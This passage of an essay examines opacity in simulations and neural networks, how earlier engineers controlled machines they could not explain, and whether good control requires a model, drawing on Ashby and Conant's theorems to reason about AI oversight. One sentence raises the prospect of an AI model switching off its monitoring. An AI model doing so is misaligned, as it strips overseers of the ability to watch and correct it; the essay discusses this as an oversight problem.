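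They could answer such questions by running the model again, but this can be slow. Beisbart cites about four hours of processor time to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3 on one type of chip. At that rate, the 1,320 months from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. Scientists who run a model often develop a feel for how it responds, though they can usually predict only the direction of a change and not its size. In Beisbart's view, this overcomes some of the opacity but doesn't show that the model was never opaque. Similarly, Hungarian is hard to learn even though some people have become fluent in it.

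All these accounts tie opacity to what people find difficult or impossible. The kind Alvarado describes does not come from an agent's limits, so it would remain even if those limits changed. A very simple program seems to fit this description. It squares a number, stores the result and discards the original. If the stored result is 9, no one, however clever or long-lived, can tell from it whether the original was 3 or −3. But a programmer can solve the problem for future runs by adding one line that saves the original. Opacity that doesn't depend on the observer may therefore be easy to remove, as long as somebody can change the system.

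### Opaque even to the people who train it

It is less clear what anyone could change about neural network training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that the learning process is opaque even to researchers with full access. They attribute this to three features that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings, which for a network are its training data.

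They illustrate the first with a formula from population biology:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

Ten steps lead from 0.51 to 0.530, and from 0.52 to 0.996. Anyone can do the steps on a pocket calculator, but very few people could guess the results.

A network with only two weights is enough to show the feedback. Suppose that it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and that the right answer is the input itself. For an input of 1, the error is L = (w₁w₂ − 1)², and training changes w₁ in proportion to

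∂L/∂w₁ = 2w₂(w₁w₂ − 1).

The correction to each weight therefore depends on the other weight, which is changing too. If both weights start at 0.1, training in small steps brings both to 1. If both start at −0.1, it brings both to −1, and if both start at 0, they never change. In a real network, each correction can depend on billions of other weights.

Training data can have equally unpredictable effects. In an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because removing them would fundamentally alter how networks learn.

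But researchers can sometimes remove the opacity and leave the sensitivity in place. One of Stein and Raidl's examples comes from Kaiming He and colleagues, who showed in 2015 that a network could learn from one set of random starting weights and fail to learn from another that differed only in its spread. He and colleagues also worked out why. Each unit in their network passed on positive sums and replaced negative ones with zero. If a unit has n inputs and the starting weights have variance v, each layer multiplies the average squared size of the signal by about

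nv/2.

With v = 1/n, a common choice at the time, the signal halves at every layer, and after 30 layers it is about a billionth of its original size. With v = 2/n, it stays roughly the same size. Researchers still can't predict how each weight will change during training, but they know how to start such a network so that it learns.

Stein and Raidl suggest looking for larger-scale descriptions of networks. Ecologists cannot follow every hunt in a forest, but they can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey. Nobody knows yet how much of a network, or of its training, people can describe this way.

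### The trouble with Sagittarius A*

In black hole imaging, the most troubling opacity was in simulations that people had written themselves. In 2022, the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, released its first image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. To interpret the image, astronomers compared their observations with simulations of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. None of the standard simulations passed all 11 of the astronomers' tests. Six less conventional ones seemed to, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The astronomers could not tell whether the problem was incomplete physics, a faulty measurement or the numerical method.

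Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque for that reason. They do not think the same opacity is a worry for M87*, a larger black hole in another galaxy, because a clear group of simulations matches the observations there. So whether this type of simulation is opaque depends on what people use it to study as well as on the code.

Doboszewski and Elder are much less worried about some learned models. Astronomers trained a neural network on asteroid trails that volunteers had marked in Hubble Space Telescope images, then used it to find 2,487 possible new trails. They could not see how the network identified the trails, but they confirmed 1,701 of them by inspecting the images. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can trust an opaque method if its training data are varied, they keep track of its biases and they have tested it in a domain they already know. In a new domain,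 its results must also agree with those of independent methods. The network remains opaque, but astronomers can do without transparency for this task because they have another way to check the results.

Even a fairly transparent method can introduce opacity through its data. A program called PRIMO produced a sharper picture of M87* by using patterns learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots. PRIMO doesn't use a deep neural network, so it is more transparent in the second of Creel's senses, the realisation of an algorithm in code. But applying it to Sagittarius A* would mean relying on a type of simulation that astronomers have not yet been able to match to that black hole.

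### Which kinds of opacity are permanent?

| Source of opacity | What helps | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosure, or an audit in confidence | Removable |
| Lack of training | Teaching | Removable if somebody understands the system |
| Missing records of a run | Logs and saved data | Removable for future runs |
| Tangled code | Clean modules | Largely removable, often at great cost |
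| Parts that interact by nature | Repeated runs, simpler models | Reducible |
| Unpredictable training | Theory on a larger scale | Reducible, to an unknown extent |
| Unknown meaning of a network's internal states | Interpretability research | Reducible, to an unknown extent |
| Too many steps to check by hand | A shorter method, if there is one | Permanent for that run |

The only opacity that clearly follows from human limits arises when a computation has too many steps for a person to follow. In practice, this is one of the less troublesome kinds, because a second computer can repeat the arithmetic. No known human limit rules out the kind of explanation that OpenAI's researchers lacked.

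## Did earlier engineers understand what they built?

Sometimes no one could explain a machine until more than a century after it was built. In the meantime, engineers found other ways to control such machines. How well those methods suit a neural network depends on the assumptions behind them.

### Steam before thermodynamics

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Natural philosophers already understood that last step. Evangelista Torricelli had argued in the 1640s that air has weight, and Denis Papin had moved a piston by condensing steam in 1690. But nobody had a theory of how heat produces work, and there was no agreement on what heat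 was.

Engine builders relied on measurement. They compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. Around 1770 John Smeaton found that engines in the north of England averaged about 6 million. He built a small experimental engine, changed one feature at a time, and used the results to design a full-size engine that reached about 9.5 million. James Watt worked out that Newcomen's engine wasted heat by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot, and more than doubled Smeaton's figure.

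The theory began with the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. Carnot took heat to be a fluid that drives an engine as it passes from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water drives a mill. He was wrong about the fluid, but right that the two temperatures limit what any engine can do, whether or not it uses steam. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt his argument on what became the first two laws of thermodynamics: energy never appears or disappears, and heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. The largest share of its heat that an engine can turn into work is

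η = 1 − T꜀/Tₕ,

where T꜀ and Tₕ are the temperatures of the cold and hot sides in kelvins. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or 21 per cent. Newcomen's engines managed about half of one per cent and Watt's about 3 per cent. Builders before Carnot could rank their engines, but they could not tell how much room there was for improvement. The formula also answers what-if questions about engines that nobody has built. Steam at 200 °C, for example, would raise the limit to 38 per cent.

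### Ether and chloroform

In October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave ether to a patient while a surgeon cut a tumour from the man's neck. Nobody knew why ether worked. Doctors could control it anyway, because its effects came on gradually, showed in the patient's breathing and movements, and wore off. Within a year the London physician John Snow had built an inhaler that regulated the strength of the vapour and described five stages for judging how deeply a patient was anaesthetised.

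Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the stronger it is. Halothane, a later anaesthetic, dissolves about 160 times as well in oil as nitrous oxide does, and has the same effect at about 1/140 of the concentration. Most researchers concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the same drugs block a purified firefly protein with no membrane present. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed a single amino acid in one receptor protein of mice, and the anaesthetic propofol no longer stopped the animals from pulling away from a painful pinch. So most researchers had inferred the wrong mechanism from a rule that predicted doses well for 80 years. Researchers still disagree about how the drugs' action on such proteins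 causes unconsciousness.

Some of this ignorance harmed patients. From 1848, some healthy people died suddenly under chloroform, often during minor operations, and doctors argued for some sixty years over whether the drug stopped the heart or the breathing. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in cats that light chloroform anaesthesia could send the heart into a fatal quivering, so anaesthetists who kept the dose low as a precaution had not been protecting their patients from this danger.

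### Forty-eight propellers

Aircraft designers in the First World War had theories of the propeller, but these were not accurate enough to design by. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University therefore spent a decade testing propellers, mostly in a wind tunnel. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, uses their work in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) as his main example of parameter variation. In this method, engineers repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing its features or operating conditions.

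Durand and Lesley described a propeller by five quantities: its pitch (how far it would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood), how the pitch changed along the blade, the blade's width, how the width changed, and the shape of the blade's cross-section. They chose three values for the pitch and two for each of the others, which gave 3 × 2⁴ = 48 model propellers. They ran each model at various speeds and measured its thrust and the power it absorbed. A designer could then estimate the performance of an untested propeller by interpolating between the nearest ones on their charts. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* extended the charts with 16 models of other forms and one with variable pitch.

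The models were three feet across, about a third of full size. To apply the results to real aircraft, Durand and Lesley needed a law of similitude, which tells engineers how measurements on a small object translate to a large one of the same shape. If the stickiness and compressibility of the air matter little, a propeller's efficiency depends only on its shape and the ratio

J = V/(nD),

where V is the air speed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. For a given J, thrust is proportional to n²D⁴ and power to n³D⁵. Suppose that a full-size propeller is three times as wide as the model and flies at twice the speed of the air in the tunnel. To keep J the same, it must turn at two-thirds of the model's rate. Its thrust is then (2/3)² × 3⁴ = 36 times the model's, and it absorbs (2/3)³ × 3⁵ = 72 times the power.

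Durand and Lesley also checked model results against flight. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926) compared five full-size propellers on an aeroplane with wind-tunnel models of similar form. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power absorbed were both 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight than expected from the models, an error designers could allow for.

All of this work drew on theory. The law of similitude comes from physics, and the engineers used some idea of how blades work to choose what to vary. The tests also gave theorists results to explain. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, a later report, compares the speed of the air behind the propeller with the speed of the blade tips, each as a multiple of the flight speed. The graph of these two quantities is a straight line within the range that matters for flying.

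### What the methods take for granted

Parameter variation works best when only a few quantities matter. Varying five quantities took 48 models. Testing every combination of twenty quantities, with three values each, would take 3²⁰ models, or about 3.5 billion.

Designers also have to assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. If they draw a straight line between two measurements a distance h apart, their error is at most

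Mh²/8,

where M is the largest size of the true curve's second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends. Testing at half the spacing cuts this bound to a quarter. If nobody can put a limit on M, two neighbouring tests say nothing definite about what happens between them.

And the tests must resemble use, which is why the flights mattered.

Engineers add a safety factor to cover the doubts that remain. An airliner's structure must bear 1.5 times the largest load that its designers expect in service. If the metal is 10 per cent weaker than intended, the structure can still bear 1.35 times that load (0.9 × 1.5), so it holds even if the load is 20 per cent higher than expected. This protects people from a mistake about the size of a load, but may not protect them from a kind of failure that the designers left out of the calculation.

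### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell that November, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had allowed for steady winds of more than 100. The best theory of the time showed that the weight of a long suspension bridge helps steady it, so designers had been making decks thinner. The main span of the Golden Gate Bridge (1937) is 168 times the depth of its deck trusses. For the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge (1939) the ratio was 209, and for Tacoma Narrows it was 350.

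The theory was sound for steady loads, but it left out the forces that arise when a deck moves in the wind. On the bridge's last morning the deck began to twist. In simplified form, the angle of twist θ obeyed

Iθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + kθ = 0,

where I is the deck's rotational inertia, k its stiffness, c its damping, and a the strength of a push from the air in proportion to the speed of twisting. The push grows with the wind. Once a is greater than c, each twist is larger than the one before. London's Millennium Bridge began to sway for a similar reason, with walkers in place of wind. Using stronger steel at Tacoma would have left c − a just as negative.

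Many textbooks mistakenly blame resonance instead, saying that the wind shed whirls of air in time with the bridge's natural swing. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan pointed out in 1991 that the whirls would have come about once a second, while the deck twisted once every five seconds.

Scale models could have revealed the danger before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was built, but nobody commissioned such tests because the designers did not consider how the deck would move in wind. Perhaps they should have, since wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, in 1854. The deck bounced in light winds from the start, and F. B. Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, built models to study the motion. He had possible remedies by 2 November 1940, five days before the collapse.

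### The roof of Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The captain landed the aircraft on Maui. Of the 95 people on board, eight were seriously injured and one died, a flight attendant swept out by the escaping air, according to *Boeing 737-200*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made about 13 flights a day, or 89,680 in total by the count in MiGFlug's *Aloha 243* (2026). On each flight the fuselage stretched as the cabin pressure rose and relaxed as it fell. Repeated stretching causes fatigue, in which cracks grow slowly under loads much too small to break the metal at once.

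Boeing's engineers had expected cracks, so they divided the skin into small panels with strips of extra metal called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap was meant to turn, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out gently. When they drove blades into pressurised sections of fuselage, the cracks did turn. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they planned for, and found no fatigue cracks. But the blade tests used sound fuselages with one large cut. On the Aloha aircraft, the glue in the joints between sheets of skin had failed, and small cracks had grown from many rivet holes in a row. These cracks joined up and ran past the straps.

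In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer uses this case to argue that some failures do not come from errors that somebody could have foreseen. He defines an epistemic accident as one caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold at the time. Engineers cannot establish that a test resembles real use in every way that matters, so they have to judge, and some reasonable judgements will be wrong. One engineer he quotes thought it practically impossible to tell, before fatigue cracking starts, whether it will start in 20 years or tomorrow. Downer contrasts these accidents with Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", which come from unlucky combinations of small faults. Such a combination may never happen again, but a false belief can lead to crashes of other aircraft of the same design until somebody corrects it.

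According to the FAA, the official investigators instead blamed the accident on Aloha's maintenance programme, which had failed to detect the failed glue and the fatigue damage. The FAA had ordered inspections of some of the joints in 1987, and a 737 with badly corroded skin had broken up over Taiwan in 1981, so the cracks were foreseeable, and people had partly foreseen them. Downer's argument is more convincing about the straps, because Boeing had good evidence that they would limit the damage if inspectors missed a crack. He doesn't excuse every failure this way. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the loss of a panel from a 737 MAX in January 2024 to a simple and preventable error. Tacoma Narrows falls somewhere in between, because the record of wrecked bridges was available to any engineer who thought it relevant.

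Since 2011, FAA rules have required makers of large airliners to state the number of flights or hours for which they have shown the structure to be free of widespread fatigue damage. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond that limit. Engineers had once relied on the straps, but each type of aircraft now has an explicit safe operating range.

### Circuits that nobody designed

People had at least chosen the parts of all these machines, but in 1996 a search program produced an electronic circuit whose parts nobody had chosen. Adrian Thompson describes the work in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a reconfigurable chip, an array of small cells whose functions and connections depend on settings in memory. The circuit was confined to a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. It had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting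 a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

The program began with 50 random settings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored the output. It then made the next 50 by keeping the best one unchanged and recombining the better ones, with two or three random changes in each. Thompson provided no clock, and each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second. Many people therefore thought the circuit could not measure the much slower tones. The best of the original 50 gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about the 4,100th generation, the output looked perfect. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

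Thompson then used a program to find out which cells mattered. It froze the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left the output frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet freezing one of them ruined the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

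The circuit was hard to analyse because it had no clear division into modules. Human designers would have used modules, partly so that they could understand the circuit, but the search program kept any setting that scored well, whatever physical effect was responsible.

Researchers who studied the circuit for longer could describe much of it as ordinary logic, and they found that the unconnected cells lay beside important signal paths and altered their timing. But they could not explain how the circuit registered the length of a pulse within 200 billionths of a second of its end, when they could detect no activity during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this. They guessed that a small electric charge was slowly building up or draining somewhere in the silicon. They did establish that every pulse resets the circuit's logic, so it is unlikely to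 go wrong after a long period of normal running, which might matter more to anyone who wanted to use the circuit than an explanation of the charge.

The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that occurred during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output started to flicker. When he loaded the settings into another region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, and it took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

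A search can also exploit the test. *The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to produce oscillators, circuits that generate their own steady signal. One of the resulting circuits instead picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell found even the legitimate oscillators hard to explain.

### Radio chips by machine learning

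Thompson's circuit was an experiment, but engineers now use similar methods to design parts for radio chips. They divide the area for a metal part into tiles, and a program selects which tiles to fill. An 18-by-18 grid allows up to 2³²⁴ (about 3 × 10⁹⁷) layouts. The resulting layouts look like QR codes. Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University told The Engineer, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

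In August 2025, Princeton University announced that it would lead a US effort to design wireless chips with AI (Princeton University, 2025). The same year, a group at the University of Southern California won the best paper award at a leading radio-chip conference for power amplifiers designed by an algorithm, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). Toohey's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Sengupta's prototypes had beaten the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, and that his group's software could produce a manufacturable layout in about six minutes. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports more cautiously that some of the designs match or exceed conventional ones.

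When one of these parts misses its specification, engineers have no established way to find out why. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as text and asked it for an equivalent circuit made of familiar components, without a calculator or other tools. The model got the main connections right in all 22 layouts, but typically placed features of the response about 16 per cent too low in frequency.

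They then gave it seven failing designs and let it change up to 12 tiles and see five simulations for each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design, the model identified a large piece of metal that was connected only to ground, and moved it to the signal path by changing two tiles. The share of power lost fell from about 17 per cent to 10 per cent, close to what the model had predicted.

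Zhou and Sengupta did not compare these repairs with a simple search that was also limited to five simulations, so the equivalent circuits may not have been necessary. The model's predictions are better evidence of understanding, because they answer the kind of what-if question Woodward had in mind. For 21 of 26 edits, the model correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall. An engineer can also check an equivalent circuit. Some of the layouts may be less alien than they look, since other researchers measured the electric fields in a machine-designed filter and found current patterns that resembled familiar components.

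### Has technology always been like this?

One possible reply to worries about neural networks is that engineers have never waited for a theory before building, and that the theory comes later. Much of the history supports this. Newcomen, Morton and Durand all produced useful results without a full explanation, and later researchers supplied at least part of one.

Some of the old methods even carry over. Before training GPT-4, which it released in 2023, OpenAI trained much smaller models and fitted their errors with a curve of the form

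L = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This was a scale-model test, and a far bolder one than using a propeller a third of full size. But it predicted an average over a great deal of text, and OpenAI reported that some particular abilities remained hard to predict.

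The old assumptions are much weaker for particular behaviours of a language model. No short list of variables describes the conditions of use. A small change of wording can change the answer, so a good result on one question may reveal little about a similar one. Tests also resemble only a small part of the work that agents do. Safety factors are hard to apply too. An engineer can make a beam 1.5 times as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which quantity to increase by such a margin to make a model less likely to switch off its monitoring.

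Earlier engineers also learned much of what they knew from accidents. This was tolerable because most accidents destroyed only one bridge or one aircraft, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model is present in every copy. Aircraft designers faced a milder form of this problem. The mistaken belief about tear straps applied to a whole fleet, but the cracks took years to grow and inspectors could look for them in the other aircraft.

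Scientists also mind unexplained designs because they want to understand how things work, so they have more to lose than an engineer who needs only a working device. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes a better design for gravitational-wave detectors that an AI model found and nobody can explain. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn warns of a "dystopia of future science" in which physicists cannot understand the solutions that computers give them. He finds this unacceptable because the purpose of physics is to understand, but he hopes that new tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

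Theory may not catch up this time. Carnot's limit on efficiency applies to every heat engine because it depends on only two temperatures. Thompson's circuit relied on quirks of one chip, so a complete explanation of it might be little help in understanding another circuit. Researchers do not yet know which a trained neural network resembles more.

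## Does controlling a system require a model of it?

In the 1780s, some forty years before Carnot's theory, engine builders began to regulate steam engines with the centrifugal governor. Two balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. When it slows down, they drop back and the throttle opens. A well-designed governor keeps the engine at a steady speed almost regardless of its load (Åström and Murray, 2006). Few people would call the governor a model of the engine. Yet Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, published a proof that seems to rule out good control without a model, though what they proved depends on what they meant by "model".

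### How many responses does a controller need?

Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early cybernetician, had begun in the 1950s with the simpler problem of how many different responses a regulator needs. He described it as a game. One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. The second player wants as few different outcomes as possible. Ashby assumed that a given response never leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances.

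Suppose a disturbance can knock the pointer of a dial to any of 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, and the regulator can turn it forward by 0, 4 or 8 places. The regulator can leave the pointer alone at positions 0 to 3, turn it by 8 from positions 4 to 7, and turn it by 4 from positions 8 to 11. The pointer then always ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3. No scheme can leave fewer than four outcomes, because each response can bring only one disturbance to a given outcome. Three responses can therefore bring at most three of the 12 disturbances to the same outcome, so there must be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes.

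Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In bits (logarithms to base 2), the dial gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, which is four outcomes. The law is a theorem about the ways to fill in a table, so no better machine can get round it. But a real system may not satisfy Ashby's assumption. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes many different blows harmless without any response from the tortoise. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such buffering by subtracting a further constant, K, from the right-hand side. If buffering makes the 12 disturbances equivalent in pairs, K is 1 bit, and three responses may leave as few as two outcomes.

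An off switch breaks the assumption more completely because it produces the same outcome, a stopped machine, whatever the disturbance. One switch can therefore deal with thousands of different faults, but only where stopping the machine is acceptable, as it usually is in a paper mill but not in an aircraft in flight.

Ashby thought the law limited even dictators. He argued that Hitler had only one man's capacity as a regulator, though people commonly said his control over Germany was total. The same limit applies to anyone who oversees many AI agents. Someone who can deal with one problem a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. If a thousand agents each raise one problem a day, and the problems need different answers, 520 problems get no individual answer.

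### Conant and Ashby's theorem

A regulator must choose the right responses as well as have enough of them. Conant and Ashby's theorem is about that choice. They illustrated it with an airport, where the regulator is the control tower and the system consists of such things as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. Disturbances, including snow, changes in demand and mechanical emergencies, affect the system. What the system does and what the tower does together determine the outcome.

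Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero if the same thing happens every time. It is 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and higher if the outcomes are more scattered. A regulator is optimal, in their sense, if no other regulator gives a lower H. They also required it to be simple, which meant that it should not choose at random where a fixed choice would do as well.

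They proved that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, r = h(s), so the regulator does the same thing whenever the system is in the same state. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Giving the response with the likelier outcome more often would make the outcome probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. (With two outcomes, going from 60:40 to 70:30 lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits.) So the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a state only among responses with the same outcome, and the simplicity condition requires it to use only one of them.

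The smallest interesting case has three equally likely states, three responses, and an outcome equal to (s + r) mod 3, the remainder when s + r is divided by 3:

| | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| s = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that always plays r = 0, or one that chooses at random, leaves all three outcomes equally likely, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. A regulator that plays 0, 2 and 1 in states 0, 1 and 2 gets outcome 0 every time, so the entropy is zero. Anyone watching this regulator can tell the system's state from each response, so the responses do represent the system in a sense.

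The picture can leave out details that don't affect what the regulator should do. Suppose there is a fourth state, s = 3, and all four are equally likely. Since 3 leaves no remainder, states 0 and 3 both require r = 0, so the regulator can treat them as one. Recording the exact state would take 2 bits on average, while recording only "0 or 3", "1" or "2" takes 1.5, and the outcome is just as steady. Similarly, an airport tower has to send arriving aircraft elsewhere when a runway is closed, whether the cause is snow or a broken-down aeroplane.

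Merging states that require different responses makes regulation worse. In the three-state system, a regulator that cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2 and uses r = 2 in both produces outcome 0 two-thirds of the time and outcome 1 otherwise, so the entropy of the outcome rises from zero to 0.92 bits.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

Conant and Ashby thought their result would "change the status of model-making from optional to compulsory". They hoped it would reassure engineers who feared that building a model was a waste of time, and they expected it to give brain science a theoretical foundation. Many psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have since cited it as proof that intelligent behaviour needs an internal model.

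Mathematicians who read the proof closely were less impressed. John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper's odd notation and could find no clear statement of what it assumed or concluded, so he proved what he guessed was the core of it. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, complained in 2021 that the title was among the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. In Conant and Ashby's proof, "model" means only a fixed rule that assigns a response to each state of the system. The regulator has direct access to that state, so it doesn't have to work out hidden variables or structure from limited information, as people usually do when they make a model.

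Such a rule can be trivial. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator of the simplest kind. Its angle also counts as a function of the hole's position, even though it is the same for every position. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the putter is therefore a model of the hole's location, which is absurd.

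The word "every" is also a problem, because the proof shows only that if optimal regulators exist, at least one of them follows a fixed rule. Others may choose at random between equally good responses. Conant and Ashby admitted this and dismissed these regulators as unnecessarily complex, but Thobani points out that a slightly random regulator may be easier to build.

A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail. In the three-state system, a regulator that produces outcome 1 every time scores as well as one that always produces outcome 0, even if 0 is a safe landing and 1 is a crash. Conant and Ashby may have thought that holding the outcome steady was the hard part and that choosing where to hold it was easy. That is true of the three-state table, where the regulator can hold any outcome, but not of an airport, where the tower could make the day's events highly predictable by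 turning every flight away.

From the 1970s, control theorists proved stricter results, known as the internal model principle. In the version Thobani examines, each state of the source of the disturbances corresponds to its own state in the controller, and the controller can keep changing in step with the source once its errors are gone. Thobani argues that even a bicycle's suspension spring can meet this standard, because the spring's length matches the height of the ground under the wheel. But the spring's length gives no prediction of the next bump. Thobani holds that a real model must make predictions about the system that someone or something can use to decide what to do. This is close to Woodward's test of answering what-if questions, and it seems the right standard for an overseer.

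### Two repairs

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator needs a model in a fuller sense. He split its work into two stages. First the regulator receives observations and stores a summary of them. Later it receives a task and must respond using only the summary and the task. Wentworth proved that the summary must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states, given the observations, if two conditions hold. The possible tasks must be so varied that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different responses in at least one of them, and the regulator must perform as well as possible while storing no more than it needs.

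In the four-state example, a regulator that will only ever face the rule (s + r) mod 3 doesn't need to store whether the state was 0 or 3. If the rule may turn out to be (s + r) mod 4, the regulator does need to store this, because state 0 still calls for r = 0 but state 3 now calls for r = 1. Someone who may face unforeseen tasks therefore needs a much fuller picture of the system than the crude one that is enough for a single fixed task.

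Wentworth's proof covers only perfect regulators with the smallest possible memory, and no real machine fits that description. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind relaxed the requirement of perfection. They showed, for a class of decision problems, that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it does nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes to those surroundings.

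Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, took a different approach. Their theorem covers every successful regulator, but the model depends partly on an observer's interpretation. They call a regulator good if there is a set of combined states of the regulator and its surroundings that are all acceptable and that the pair never leaves once in it. An observer can use this set to assign a "belief" to each state of the regulator. The belief is the list of conditions in the surroundings that can occur with that state in the set.

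For example, a thermostat might switch a heater on at 19 °C, switch it off at 21 °C, and otherwise leave it as it is. If the room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, the room and heater cycle through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees while the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 while it is off. Virgo and colleagues proved that such beliefs always change consistently as new readings come in, as a careful reasoner's would, apart from some forgetting.

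Virgo and colleagues' theorem also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its one "belief", that the door is in some position it can hold, never changes. They accept that this counts as a model but call it trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. Because some good regulators have only trivial models, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Their result is more general than the original but less useful to an overseer, because the observer had to know how the room responds to the heater before writing down the thermostat's beliefs.

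### Control by correcting errors

The thermostat also has no model of the weather. It compares the room's temperature with the set temperature and acts on the difference. On a cold day it runs the heater for longer.

Conant and Ashby knew about this kind of control and considered it inferior. They compared two ways a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in its brain raises heat production, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin do better. In a stream of ice-cold air, they trigger extra heat before the blood cools, and its temperature even rises. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all the variation, whereas one that senses the cause may do so in principle.

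How much variation remains depends on how strongly the regulator reacts. Suppose that cold weather cools a room by d degrees an hour, and that for each degree of error a heater warms it by k degrees an hour. The error settles where the two balance, at

e = d/k.

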